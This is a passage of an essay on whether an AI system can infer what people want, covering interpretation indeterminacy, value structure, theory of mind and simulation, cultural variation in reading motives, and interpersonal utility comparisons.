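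Davidson also accepts that different interpretations can be equally good, and he compares them to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that critics doubt whether the differences are always so superficial. The picnic example suggests that they aren't, because a machine that switched from steady Karl's values to hopeful Karl's would move the picnic to Sunday, whereas converting Fahrenheit to centigrade changes no one's plans. The comparison holds only if the machine keeps each set of values paired with the beliefs that belong with it.

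Lewis tolerates less indeterminacy. He accepts it where no interpretation fits all the principles and several compromises are equally good, as may happen with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refuses to accept that two interpretations could both fit perfectly and disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If someone proved that they could, he says, it would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. He admits that this is a matter of faith. On his view, an engineer with two well-fitting interpretations should look for a missing principle, but he doesn't suggest where to look.

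Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume realism, which treats beliefs, desires and meanings as real in the way mentalists treat preferences. If the person has a definite belief that the best method leaves open, the method has missed a fact. They think it would be foolhardy to expect a better decision theory to supply it. Ludwig, in *Meaning, Truth and Interpretation*, also argues that the radical interpreter can't reach his goal with the data Davidson allows. Some realists would look for the missing fact in conscious experience, and even Lewis's complete physical description might then leave it out.

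Daniel Dennett's view lies between these. He said we take the intentional stance when we predict a physical system by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson class this as a kind of anti-realism, because on Dennett's account we project these categories onto the physical world. But Dennett also insisted that the predictions succeed because they pick up real patterns in behaviour, which an observer who refused to take the stance would miss. On this view, predicting a hidden week of the man's log is a meaningful test, because a system can be objectively better or worse at finding the pattern. If two patterns predict his behaviour equally well, there may be no further fact about which one describes his actual beliefs and desires.

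No test result could show which of these philosophers is right, because they disagree about whether there is anything left to discover after all the tests. But their disagreement affects what an engineer can honestly claim. If two interpretations are equally good, a realist should report uncertainty about what the man wants, while a follower of Quine should admit that choosing between them is a decision, and could reasonably leave it to the man.

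### Inferring values that nobody has shown

Even a perfect account of the man's evenings would cover only a small part of what he cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) calls this the value generalization problem. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He inferred this from things that almost everyone values, such as health.

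De Font-Reaulx argues that human values have a rational structure that makes such inferences possible. People want many things because they expect them to lead to other things they want. He writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that it might affect. In the simplest case, the impact is the change that o makes to the probability of x, in the person's own opinion, multiplied by how much better it is for the person if x happens than if it doesn't.

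His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to her, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. That reduction is worth 0.15 × 100 = 15 to her. If her dislike of the needle takes away 3, being vaccinated is worth 12 overall. A standard inverse reinforcement learning system might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It would then keep recommending vaccination even if the vaccine stopped working.

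This is an advantage because a list of how much Miriam values each outcome leaves out why she values it, and the reason allows a system to predict her attitude to something new. De Font-Reaulx thinks this also makes it fairly easy to infer that people would object to unprecedented catastrophes, since a catastrophe would destroy most of what they already value. That seems right for the clearest cases. It is harder to infer Miriam's attitude to a pill that removed the need to sleep. The pill would give her more time for everything she cares about, but she might also miss sleeping, and the structure doesn't determine which would matter more to her.

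Inferring Miriam's basic values from the vaccination is also harder than the example suggests. As with Karl's umbrella, an impact of 15 would also fit someone who values avoiding flu at 30 and expects the vaccine to cut her risk by 50 percentage points. She may instead not mind flu much, and want the vaccination because her employer requires it or because she is visiting a frail relative. De Font-Reaulx relies on prior information about people's beliefs and values to choose between such explanations. For instance, if a shopper who hates anchovies picks up a tin of them, he probably mistook it for tuna.

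De Font-Reaulx presents the structure as a discovery and says that it has overwhelming support from neuroscience, where many studies explain motivation by the brain's calculations of expected value. Those studies support the claim that people assess options partly by their expected consequences, but offer less support for the claim that all of a person's values fit together in one consistent hierarchy. Preference reversals, for instance, suggest that people don't always base their answers on a single scale.

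He also defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how they would judge it if they encountered it, so people can value things they have never thought about. This assumes there is one judgement they would make, which may not be true of constructed preferences.

A system can either find the structure or presuppose it, depending on how it uses it. Suppose Miriam refuses the vaccine, although the system had inferred that she wants to avoid flu. It could conclude that she thinks the vaccine doesn't work, is terrified of needles, or cares less about flu than it thought. If the system may choose whichever explanation keeps her values rational, no refusal could count against the structure, because the system assumed it from the start. A fairer test would be to measure her beliefs and some of her values separately, predict her attitude to something she had never been offered, and then offer it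 to her. The scorpion is too easy a test, since nearly everyone would give the same answer.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a system should do when someone's values rest on a false belief. He imagines a person who values smoking only because they think it hardly affects their health. Suppose they value the enjoyment at 5 and the harm they expect at −1, but would value the actual harm at −20 if they knew about it. Smoking is worth 4 to them under their current belief and −15 under the corrected one. The formula gives both numbers, but the designers need a normative assumption to decide which one the system should act on.

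## Whether reading people takes a mind like theirs

A radical interpreter has to work out every conclusion, but in daily life people read one another with little effort. The wife of the man who watches videos sees him close the app at midnight, sigh, and move his unread novel back to the top of the pile by the bed. She concludes at once that he regrets the evening, and he would probably agree. Her speed is puzzling if behaviour fits many different sets of values.

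### A faculty that people share

Armstrong's explanation is that people share a mental faculty for interpreting others, which he calls an empathy module or theory of mind. People use it to infer from someone's behaviour what that person wants and how sensibly they are pursuing it. Empathy here means insight into another person's mental states, so a skilled con artist may have a great deal of it while lacking sympathy, which is concern for the other person.

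The faculty is very similar between people, so two friends of the man will usually reach similar conclusions about him, and he reaches much the same ones when he applies it to himself. Armstrong infers that the question of what people want has a rough answer that most of them could accept, at least in familiar circumstances. In the terms of his theorem with Mindermann, the faculty supplies the normative assumptions that behaviour can't, such as the wife's assumption that the man didn't want to be unhappy when he sighed.

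Armstrong's evidence for the faculty comes from two kinds of error. One is anthropomorphising, in which people attribute motives to the wind, the stars or the stock market. They apply a faculty suited to human beings to things that have no human motives, and are confident in the result. The opposite error is dehumanising, in which people see the members of an out-group as more alike, more organised and more united than they are, and often as deliberately evil. If the faculty were weaker, people would anthropomorphise less but misread each other more often. Armstrong concludes that the faculty evolved in humans and that nobody could derive it from logic alone. If we met aliens, we would interpret their motives in ways they thought wrong, and they would do the same to us, however much information each side had.

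Steve Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who studies how the brain works, suggested treating the two errors as opposites. Byrnes thinks people partly choose when to empathise. A torturer finds it painful to imagine the victim's feelings and learns to stop imagining them, while a child enjoys imagining the feelings of a teddy bear. But he doubts that someone who dehumanises others loses the ability to understand their motives. A prison guard who feels nothing for the prisoners can still tell that one of them is trying to escape.

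Armstrong replied that he meant only the cases in which dehumanising leads to misinterpretation. He argued that these are common, since many psychopaths end up in prison and torturers extract less true information than ordinary interrogators do, though he added that this was not a universal law. The point about psychopaths is weak evidence, because successful psychopaths are harder to find and count, and those in prison may have been reckless rather than bad at reading people.

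The two errors also leave open whether a human-like faculty is necessary. Both can lead to bad predictions, and an observer needs no special insight to see that the sacrifice didn't calm the storm or that the supposedly united enemy has split into factions. Meteorologists predict storms far better than their ancestors did because they ignore motives. The errors suggest that the faculty works for people and not for weather, but some other method might work for people too.

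### Learning what "flooping" means

Byrnes thinks a learner could pick up the ordinary concept of motivation without any special faculty, the way they learn the concept of a doorknob. Someone who hears the word "doorknob" in ten situations looks for what those situations have in common. The examples will probably all be clear, so the learner will be unsure what to say about objects that are only partly like doorknobs.

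He illustrates this with a new factory worker who spends the first day following a colleague called Alice. A few times a day, Alice says that the Big Machine is "flooping again", hits it, and says she thinks that fixed it. The worker gradually notices that a flooping machine usually makes a certain noise, has a loose belt and has a gear out of place, though none of these signs is always present. In time the worker can use the word about as well as Alice, but in some cases neither of them could say whether the machine is really flooping.

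Byrnes argues that aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in the same way, without having human desires or biases, if we gave them labelled examples and plenty of unlabelled information about people. After enough cases, such as "wants to braid their hair" and "wants to be accepted", they would form a general concept of wanting. One of his examples of a useful label is that a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. The aliens would have to sort the world into categories roughly like ours, which Byrnes finds plausible because they live in the same universe.

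Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, even if the category has fuzzy edges, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents. He pointed to his theorem with Mindermann and said that knowing every physical fact wouldn't help.

Byrnes didn't dispute the theorem, but thought it applied only to attempts to fit a person to a mathematical model of a roughly rational agent pursuing a reward function. People don't fit that model, so he wasn't surprised that there is no best way to force them into it. Armstrong pointed out that the theorem covers any agent pursuing a reward function, however irrational. Byrnes accepted the correction but said his argument still stood. In his view, one could build a system that merely predicts people, show it many examples labelled "this is human motivation", and let it form a loose category around them.

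The theorem doesn't rule this out. But the labels come from people, who use the faculty Armstrong describes, and every label brings in a normative assumption. Someone who writes "she wants a walk" has already rejected the interpretation that she is trying to stay indoors and failing. Byrnes's aliens can therefore do without the faculty if they have a large enough sample of the judgements it produces. The aliens who misread us in Armstrong's example have no such sample. A language model is more like Byrnes's aliens, because it is trained on human writing, which contains an enormous number of remarks about what people want.

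Armstrong and Byrnes disagree mostly about how much the clear examples settle. Suppose in 980 of 1,000 labelled examples, people say they want something, pursue it when they can, and are glad afterwards. A learner that equates wanting with what people say will get all 980 right, and so will one that equates it with what people pursue. The two learners will give different answers about the man with the unread novel, who says he wants to read and doesn't.

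Labels for cases like his would help only if the people writing them agreed. Byrnes expects that a normal person, asked about such an edge case, would reply "I don't know, what exactly do you mean by that question?" If so, the everyday concept of wanting doesn't settle such cases, and more labels won't either. An exact definition would have to cover every case. Byrnes doubts that one exists, though he understands why someone writing a specification for a powerful AI system would hope for one.

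Alice can live with a fuzzy concept because she can also check whether the machine runs properly. When she isn't sure that it is flooping, she can hit it and see if that helps. The man's assistant can start a video or open the novel and see what he does, but whether his evening went better depends on what he wanted, which is still in doubt.

Armstrong has since worked on how a machine should extend a concept beyond the examples it learned from. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, describes a system that has learned to recognise hot dogs and then encounters a new combination of sausage and bread. It also discusses how special relativity affects the concept of mass. At everyday speeds an object has one mass, but at about 87% of the speed of light, physicists can say its mass is unchanged or has doubled, depending on which of two definitions they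 use. They can choose the more convenient definition because they adjust the other formulas to match and predict the same motion either way. In cases like Karl's picnic, a designer choosing between two ways of extending "what he wants" can't simply pick the more convenient one.

### A theory of minds, or a mind to borrow

Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how people read one another, and their theories have different consequences for a machine. Theory-theorists think we understand minds with the same kind of tool that scientists use for other hidden causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997), they hold that we apply a network of principles connecting beliefs, desires and actions. The man's wife might rely on the principle that people who fail to do what they intended often regret it. She succeeds if she correctly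 infers the mental states behind his sigh, and the evidence for this is that she can explain and predict what he does.

Theory-theorists disagree about where the principles come from. Some think they are inborn. Alison Gopnik and others think children work them out from evidence, much as scientists do, and typically understand by about age four that someone can have a false belief. Cecilia Heyes thinks children learn them from their culture, as they learn to read. On all these views, a machine unlike us would lack only information. It might predict people badly at first, but once it had learned the principles, it could justify its conclusions by the same evidence we use.

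Simulation theorists think that people mostly don't need a theory of how minds work to understand each other, because each person can use their own mind as a model. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) puts it, "we just do the ticking for them". A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move imagines being in the opponent's position, decides what to do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She succeeds if her imagined decision resembles the real one.

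An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* uses the example of a lost credit card to show how clumsy it would be to predict people's behaviour with a theory. A principle that predicts what the card's owner will do would have to cover what they think will happen if they do nothing, how much they want to avoid that, and whether they expect the remedy to cause something worse. It is easier to ask what you would do yourself.

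Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, argues that simulation is even simpler than this, because people start from the world they share with others rather than from their own mental states. He compares this to video compression, in which each frame begins as a copy of the last and the software records only the changes. If someone steps aside, we explain it by the puddle in the path. We need to think about their mind only if they walk straight into the puddle while looking at their phone. We find the causes of emotions in a similar way. If a rival looks delighted beside a list of prizewinners, you look for what would please someone in her position, which is seeing her own name on the list, not yours.

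On Gordon's account, the observer takes the mental system that plans her own actions and runs it in reverse to find the goal behind someone else's. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum had proposed something similar, but in their version the observer reverses a theory of how people plan, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. They acknowledged that a simulation account would fit their data just as well, so we can't tell which method people use from how well they recognise goals. Gordon prefers simulation because a brain that can reuse its own planning system doesn't have to store a separate model of one. That is a reasonable argument about brains, but a machine with plenty of memory doesn't have the same need to save space.

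Gordon expects the method to work less well between distant cultures, where the observer has to correct more of what she took for granted. A machine that had never been hungry, tired or embarrassed would need even more corrections, but enough information about people could make up for this problem of prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on simulation describes a character, Rosanna-the-Super-Reasoner, who relies on information in this way. She forms an image of a yellow banana by reasoning from her detailed knowledge of vision, while other people do so by reusing their visual system. She isn't simulating by the entry's definition, but that doesn't matter if only the image is needed.

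In the philosopher Alvin Goldman's version, a machine's lack would be more serious. He thinks the observer simulates the other person's state, recognises it by introspection, and then attributes it to that person. If the man's wife had never felt regret, she would have nothing to recognise. She might learn to apply the word correctly without grasping what it means. People trying to imagine unfamiliar experiences also have this difficulty. Gordon denies that introspection is necessary.

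There is some evidence that people use their own feelings to read others. Damage to a brain area that registers bodily sensations severely impairs the ability to recognise emotions in faces. Mirror neurons are active both when an animal grasps something and when it sees another do so, though critics suspect that this activity depends on understanding the action rather than producing that understanding. At most, these findings show how humans read others, not that a machine has to do it the same way.

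Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that the difference between the two theories can easily disappear. If you could unhook your heart and feed it pretend inputs, you could predict how fast someone else's heart will beat after three flights of stairs. Each feature of your heart, such as its size, would play the role of one statement in a theory of hearts, so having a heart you could experiment on would in effect give you such a theory. Likewise, having a mind you could unhook and experiment on would in effect give you a theory of minds.

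Heal thinks the real difference is that theory-theorists treat knowing about people's thoughts as separate from knowing about the things they think about. In her view, the ability to think about someone's thoughts is an extension of the ability to think about their subject. To work out what the man will conclude about his novel, his wife has to think about the novel herself. Heal allows that people also know some general truths about beliefs and desires, but these are too general to predict his conclusion. She suspects no human being could know a theory detailed enough to do it.

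In *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside*, Heal gives shared rationality the central role in understanding other people. On this view, a machine that could follow the man's reasoning about books and videos would have much of what it needed to understand his thoughts, whatever it was made of. A machine that couldn't follow his reasoning would predict him badly. But shared rationality is most useful when people reason well. His wife can work out why he would want to finish the novel by thinking about the book itself, but she can't work out why he watched another video that way.

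### Whether understanding a reason means feeling its pull

Historians argued about something similar in the nineteenth century. Johann Gustav Droysen and Wilhelm Dilthey held that studying human beings needs its own method, *Verstehen* (German for "understanding"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* quotes Dilthey's slogan that "we explain nature, but understand the life of the soul". R. G. Collingwood later argued that historians have to re-enact the thoughts of the people they study. On this view, a historian succeeds when she sees why someone's reasons made sense to them as reasons.

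Carl Hempel objected that this confuses finding a hypothesis with justifying it. A historian may feel sure that she would have surrendered the fortress as its commander. That could suggest why the commander surrendered, but to justify the explanation she needs evidence that people like him tend to act that way in situations like his. William Dray replied that explanations by reasons appeal to principles about what it makes sense to do, not to regularities. But such a principle shows at most that the commander should have surrendered, not that he surrendered for that reason.

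Karsten Stueber, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, accepts part of Hempel's objection but thinks that justifying a claim about someone's reasons still requires empathy. A man's desire to know how a novel ends is a reason for him to read tonight only in combination with many other thoughts, such as that it isn't too late and that nobody needs the light off. Nobody has a general theory of which thoughts are relevant on a given occasion, a difficulty that philosophers call the frame problem. Stueber concludes that an interpreter needs the practical ability to re-enact the other person's thinking. A system without that ability could predict that the man will read tonight but couldn't justify the claim that he reads because he wants to know the ending.

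This argument is strongest against a system that works from a written list of rules. A system that has learned from many human examples may be good at picking out what is relevant without having a theory of it, as Stueber thinks people do. He would then need a further argument that re-enactment is necessary.

In *'Radical' simulationism*, Gordon (1996) calls a way of understanding people "cold" if the interpreter only reasons from some beliefs to others, without needing to draw on her own feelings, motives or ability to decide what to do. One can use this distinction to argue that a cold interpreter never really understands a reason, because a reason has to count in favour of doing something, not just cause it. Suppose the man wants to read on because he is forty pages from the end. To re-enact this, his wife has to think of those forty pages and feel some inclination to pick up the book,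 as he does. On this argument, a system that can't feel any inclination could record that people near the end of a book usually finish it, but couldn't see why being near the end is a reason to go on.

If this is right, the system lacks understanding, though it might still predict him perfectly. Gordon makes the broader claim that even our understanding of concepts such as belief and desire depends on being able to simulate others.

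But an interpreter can understand a reason without being moved to act on it. A detective can see that a murderer killed for money without feeling any temptation to kill. She does need to be capable of wanting money, and to imagine how strongly he wanted it. The argument therefore requires that an interpreter can be moved by something, and can imagine being moved by what concerns other people. Gordon's distinction doesn't settle whether a machine could meet this requirement just by pursuing goals of its own, or would also have to feel something.

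People don't always meet the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of school shooters, whose stated motives most of us cannot imagine treating as reasons. We fall back on a more detached explanation, such as that isolated or depressed people sometimes do such things. A machine that couldn't take anyone's reasons into its own thinking would have to explain everyone this way. Its explanations might still be accurate, as our explanations of the shooter can be.

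Hutto, in *Understanding reasons without reenactment*, also thinks that Stueber demands too much, because knowing someone's story is often enough. A wife who finds novels boring could understand perfectly well why her husband is determined to finish one if she knows that his late father gave it to him. Hutto says that Stueber has yet to produce a convincing case in which knowing the story isn't enough. Someone who sides with Gordon could answer that the wife understands the story only because she has loved and lost people too. A system that had only the story might not recognise that an audiobook of the same novel would be a poor substitute. But that mistake would show in its predictions or recommendations, and more information about people might correct it.

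### Seeing the regret in his face

Both theory and simulation require the man's wife to get from his sigh, which she can observe, to a state of mind she can't. In *Empathy and Interpersonal Understanding*, Zahavi objects that both accounts treat other people's minds as hidden. He belongs to the phenomenological tradition, which starts from careful description of experience. Earlier in that tradition, Max Scheler argued that we recognise some mental states directly, in faces, gestures and tones of voice. Edith Stein held that empathy is a kind of experience in its own right, not an inference from one's own case. As *Direct perception and simulation* points out, simulation theorists also make empathy central, but the two sides use the word for quite different things.

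On this view, the wife succeeds when she sees her husband's regret, and she can check her impression by looking again or talking to him. If some motives are visible in what people do, they are as much a part of the world as doorknobs are, which would support Byrnes against Armstrong.

But someone who sees anger in a storm may not notice any inference either, so seeming to see a mental state directly doesn't guarantee that it is there. Theodor Lipps, whose work made empathy a central topic in this debate, first used the concept to explain beauty. He thought that a sunset looks beautiful because people unconsciously project their own feelings into it. Similarly, he thought that we see anger in a face because we tend to imitate the face inwardly. Stein and Scheler rejected this account, partly because Lipps hadn't shown that feeling one's way into another person is any better than projection.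 Their alternative also needs some way to tell real perception from the storm-watcher's mistake.

The direct perception view is also most convincing for emotions and simple actions, such as reaching for a cup. A man's face doesn't show whether he wants to read more or only thinks he ought to. For complicated cases like this, many philosophers sympathetic to the view say we fit what someone does into a larger story or cultural pattern.

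A system with a camera might label the man's sigh "regret" as reliably as his wife does. A phenomenologist could still say that it has classified a pattern of movement without perceiving regret. On this view, the system would lack understanding even if its predictions were as good as hers. The assistant on his phone never sees his face, a more ordinary problem that a camera would solve.

### When everyone agrees

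Armstrong raises an objection to his own view. If goals are only interpretations, it is hard to see how misjudging a stranger's motives can be an error. He answers that an error is a departure from the interpretation humans broadly share, which also tends to match how people interpret themselves. Since no two people interpret others in exactly the same way, this shared standard will always be somewhat uncertain.

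On that definition, agreement among people is what makes a reading of someone's values correct. Someone who thinks the man has a definite preference, whatever others think, can use agreement only as evidence, and has to ask how independent the observers are. Suppose two readings of the man are equally likely, and each of three friends picks the right one 70% of the time. If they judge independently, all three will be right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and all three wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so a unanimous verdict is right 93% of the time. If they all make the same judgement because they have the same faculty, their verdict is right only 70% of the time, and asking a hundred more friends with that faculty won't improve it.

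Armstrong's explanation of why people agree therefore makes their agreement weaker evidence. The man's acceptance of his friends' verdict is also weaker evidence if he used the same faculty to judge himself, although he has evidence they lack, such as what he was thinking at midnight. People may also share a motive for misreading someone. If empathising is partly a choice, as Byrnes thinks, a group of guards may all find it more comfortable not to understand their prisoners.

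Research on how people in different cultures explain behaviour is a useful test because observers from different cultures are more likely to make different mistakes. Macmillan's *Culture*, from a psychology textbook, describes a 1984 study in which Joan Miller asked people to explain everyday actions. Earlier research had led psychologists to expect people to overestimate how much behaviour depends on the person and underestimate the situation, which is called the fundamental attribution error. Among explanations that cited the person or the situation, Miller calculated the share that cited the person's character or attitudes. According to Macmillan's *Cultural difference in making attributions*, this share was higher in the United States than among Hindus in India. The difference was larger for adults than for children, which suggests that people learn part of how they read others as they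 grow up.

Morris and Peng found a similar contrast in *Culture and Cause*. American and Chinese students differed in how they saw the causes of social events but not physical ones. English-language newspapers also put more weight on the criminal's character than Chinese-language newspapers did in reports of the same crimes. *Culture and Causal Cognition* traces such differences to broader habits of thought, in which Westerners attend mainly to an object and East Asians to its surroundings. We would expect such habits to affect explanations of physical events too, but the students did not differ on those. If the variation is specific to explanations of people's behaviour, it affects the faculty that Armstrong relies on.

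These results don't refute him, because he claims only that people agree in broad outline. An American and an Indian observer could both see that a man who pushes onto a train wants to catch it, even if one blames his rudeness and the other the crowd. But the difference matters when a machine has to generalise from what he did. If he is rude, he will probably push in other queues, and if the crowd was to blame, he may not. Similarly, one observer might say that the man with the videos loves them and another that the app keeps starting the next one, and each could find many people in their own country who agree.

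Americans can also agree with one another and be wrong. Psychologists can call the attribution error an error because they control the situation. If an experimenter tells people which side of a debate to argue, an observer who takes their speeches for their real opinions is mistaken, no matter how many other observers do the same. *Cultural Variations in Cognition* reports that the error does not occur in India, China and Japan. That may overstate the contrast, since Miller's figures show a difference in how often people mention character. Neither group's figure is correct just because it is lower.

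In *Other Folks' Theories of Mind and Behavior*, Lillard asks more generally whether the European and American understanding of the mind is universal, and reviews reports of cultural variation from anthropologists and psychologists. If that understanding isn't universal, Byrnes's learner will acquire its labellers' concept of wanting. Labels from several cultures would at least show where people disagree, and a designer could treat those disagreements as a warning that the answer depends on the observer.

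An experiment, such as switching off automatic playback, can often settle a disagreement about causes. If people agree about the causes but still disagree about what the man wants, the designers have to decide whose interpretation counts. A simple majority would be a poor rule for interpreting members of a dehumanised group, since most observers may share the same false picture of them. Armstrong's standard gives some protection because it also includes people's interpretations of themselves. Members of the group can object to what others say about them, but a designer who collects interpretations only from outsiders won't hear those objections.

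## Comparing how much two people want something

Observers can agree completely about what each of two people wants and still not know which of them wants it more. Alice and Bob, who share a flat, both want the last cookie and ask their AI assistant who should have it. To give the cookie to whoever would gain more, the assistant needs to compare how much each of them wants it. Economists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility, where utility is a number that represents how much someone wants something.

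### Multiplying by ten

The assistant can measure each person's preferences separately with gambles, as Ramsey proposed. For each person, it sets having nothing at 0 and having the cookie at 10. Bob is indifferent between an apple and a 40% chance of the cookie, so the apple is worth 4 to him. Alice is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of the cookie, so the apple is worth 6 to her. The cookie is worth 10 to both of them only because the assistant set it at 10 for each. The table shows two other scales that fit Bob's choices equally well.

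| Bob's scale | Nothing | Apple | Cookie | 40% chance of the cookie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Multiplied by 10, plus 7 | 7 | 47 | 107 | 47 |

Bob makes the same choices on every row. In general, if u represents someone's preferences among gambles, then so does

r × u + s

for any positive number r and any number s. Mathematicians call this change a positive affine transformation and say that utility is unique up to such transformations.

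The choice of s doesn't affect who gains more from the cookie, because that depends only on differences. Bob's gain on the last row is 107 − 7 = 100, the same as on the row above. (Which of them is better off overall depends on levels. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008), the economist John Harsanyi points out that some theories of justice need comparisons of differences and others need comparisons of levels.) The choice of r does matter, because Bob's gain is equal to Alice's on the first row and ten times hers on the second. Alice could know all of Bob's preferences and still have no reason to choose one row over the other.

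Harsanyi's *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* gives the example of someone who risks his life to escape a government that has barred him from university. His escape is good evidence that he values education highly compared with his own safety. But he would have taken the same risk if all his desires were ten times as strong, so his escape doesn't show how his desire for education compares with anyone else's.

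### A disagreement that no test could settle

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) argued that two observers who disagree about whether a man prefers one thing to another can ask him or watch what he chooses. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than his neighbour gets from £2,000, examining the two men's blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction". Asking them wouldn't help either, because each may sincerely claim to get more, and neither can look into the other's mind.

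Robbins also imagined a visitor who insists that members of his own caste can get ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower one. Robbins thought we could not prove this view wrong, however hateful we might find it, any more than we could prove that everyone's capacity is equal. According to Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he wrote in 1938 that economists should go on assuming equal capacity when they compare people's satisfaction, but should admit that their reasons are more ethical than scientific.

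The usual reply to the claim that such comparisons are meaningless is that people make them constantly, and not at random. Harsanyi gives the example of a family that has one nut left at the end of a trip and has to decide who needs it most. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (2016), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman describe a man who gives $5 for a mosquito net because he is sure that the child who sleeps under it will gain more than he loses. People also revise these judgements when they learn more, for instance that one person has missed lunch. Harsanyi accepts that people often get comparisons wrong, especially across cultures, but a comparison can be wrong only if it is meaningful.

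This reply is strongest when people's circumstances differ greatly. Suppose a missed lunch makes a cookie five times as valuable to anyone. Then hungry Bob gains more from the cookie than well-fed Alice unless her feelings are generally at least five times as strong as his, which few people would believe. If both have eaten, a much smaller difference in sensitivity would determine who gains more, and everyday confidence in such comparisons is a poor guide to differences that small.

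Whether a test is possible also depends on what the assistant is comparing. Greaves and Lederman note that hedonists, who identify well-being with pleasant experience, could appeal to similarities between people's brain states. In *Welfare Economics*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit of comparison. If Alice can distinguish three such steps between having no cookie and having one, and Bob can distinguish six, then by this measure Bob gains more from a cookie. The number of steps might be measurable, but using it this way assumes that a barely noticeable step matters equally in everyone, and Bob may just be better at telling similar feelings apart.

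### Being Alice, being Bob

Harsanyi thinks people make these comparisons by imaginative empathy, much as simulation theorists think we read minds. Alice imagines being in Bob's position with his tastes, upbringing and temperament, and asks how much she would then enjoy the cookie. If she hated fish and imagined only his circumstances, she would conclude that he couldn't enjoy fish either.

Philosophers call a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another an extended preference. Extended preferences can supply the missing unit. Suppose a neighbour, Carol, has to choose between two imaginary coin tosses. The first makes her Alice with the cookie on heads and Bob without it on tails. The second makes her Alice without the cookie on heads and Bob with it on tails. If V is the value she gives to each possibility, she prefers the first toss when

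V(Alice with) − V(Alice without) > V(Bob with) − V(Bob without)

Her choice therefore shows whose gain she considers larger. The assistant can treat her judgement as the answer only if other neighbours would choose the same way.

Harsanyi expects that fully informed people would agree on how much two people want something. He uses a function, V, that gives a person's utility based on their circumstances and everything that shapes their tastes, such as genes, education and experience. Since those factors account for all the differences between people, V should be the same for everyone. Our estimates of V are poor, but on this view there is a correct answer.

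The argument relies on what Harsanyi calls the similarity postulate: after allowing for known differences in taste, education and so on, people's basic psychological reactions are much the same. He admits that no direct observation could confirm this, but defends it as the kind of assumption scientists make when they prefer a simpler theory, because it would be arbitrary to suppose that two people who behave identically differ in some hidden way. He also argues that we already rely on it when we assume that other people are conscious. That gives us good reason to think Bob enjoys cookies, but weaker reason to think he enjoys them exactly as intensely as Alice does, since people who are equally conscious could still differ in how strongly they feel things.

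### Why the neighbours may disagree

The main criticism of Harsanyi is that explaining why people's preferences differ doesn't make those people agree. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, says that he would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because an academic has some chance of adding to knowledge. He cares about this now, though he knows he wouldn't as an adviser, and he expects an adviser to have the opposite preference. Describing the upbringing that produced each set of values doesn't remove the disagreement, because his own upbringing still shapes how he judges the two descriptions.

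Broome traces the mistake to formulas that mix what people have preferences about with what causes those preferences. Suppose a person's preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on their age, t:

U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

With 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, U is 3.89 at age 50 and 3.93 at 60, but the increase doesn't mean that the person would rather be 60. Multiplying U by 100/t gives a formula that represents the same preferences at every age, yet its value falls from 7.78 at 50 to 6.55 at 60. We can use either formula to compare mixtures of comfort and excitement at one age, but not to decide which age is better. Likewise, even if a complete science of psychology let us explain how Alice and Bob came to have their preferences, we might still not know how to convert her numbers into his.

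If Carol and the other neighbours disagree, the assistant might try to combine their views. It could follow them whenever they are unanimous, and follow Alice and Bob about their own lives. Greaves and Lederman show that these two reasonable rules can conflict. Suppose Alice and Bob would each rather have a cookie than not. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Alice without a cookie than Bob with one, and would rather be Bob without a cookie than Alice with one. The assistant must then conclude that

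- Alice with a cookie is better off than Alice without one,
- Alice without one is better off than Bob with one,
- Bob with one is better off than Bob without one, and
- Bob without one is better off than Alice with one.

The ranking is circular. This can happen only if Alice thinks Bob is better off without the cookie he wants, and Bob thinks the same about Alice. Requiring everyone to accept other people's preferences about their own lives would prevent it, but Greaves and Lederman argue that a theory based on extended preferences can't justify this requirement without creating other serious problems.

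Neither Broome nor Greaves and Lederman reject comparisons between people. Broome is sure that such comparisons are possible but thinks they must rest on something other than preferences. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, finds that several more recent proposals still can't compare how strong two people's preferences are.

Harsanyi could answer that people disagree much more about whole careers than about cookies. He thinks critics have exaggerated how hard it is to make these comparisons for ordinary goods, and Carol and her neighbours may well agree about who would enjoy the cookie more. But they may agree simply because they have learned the same habits of comparison.

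### Experiences that nobody has had yet

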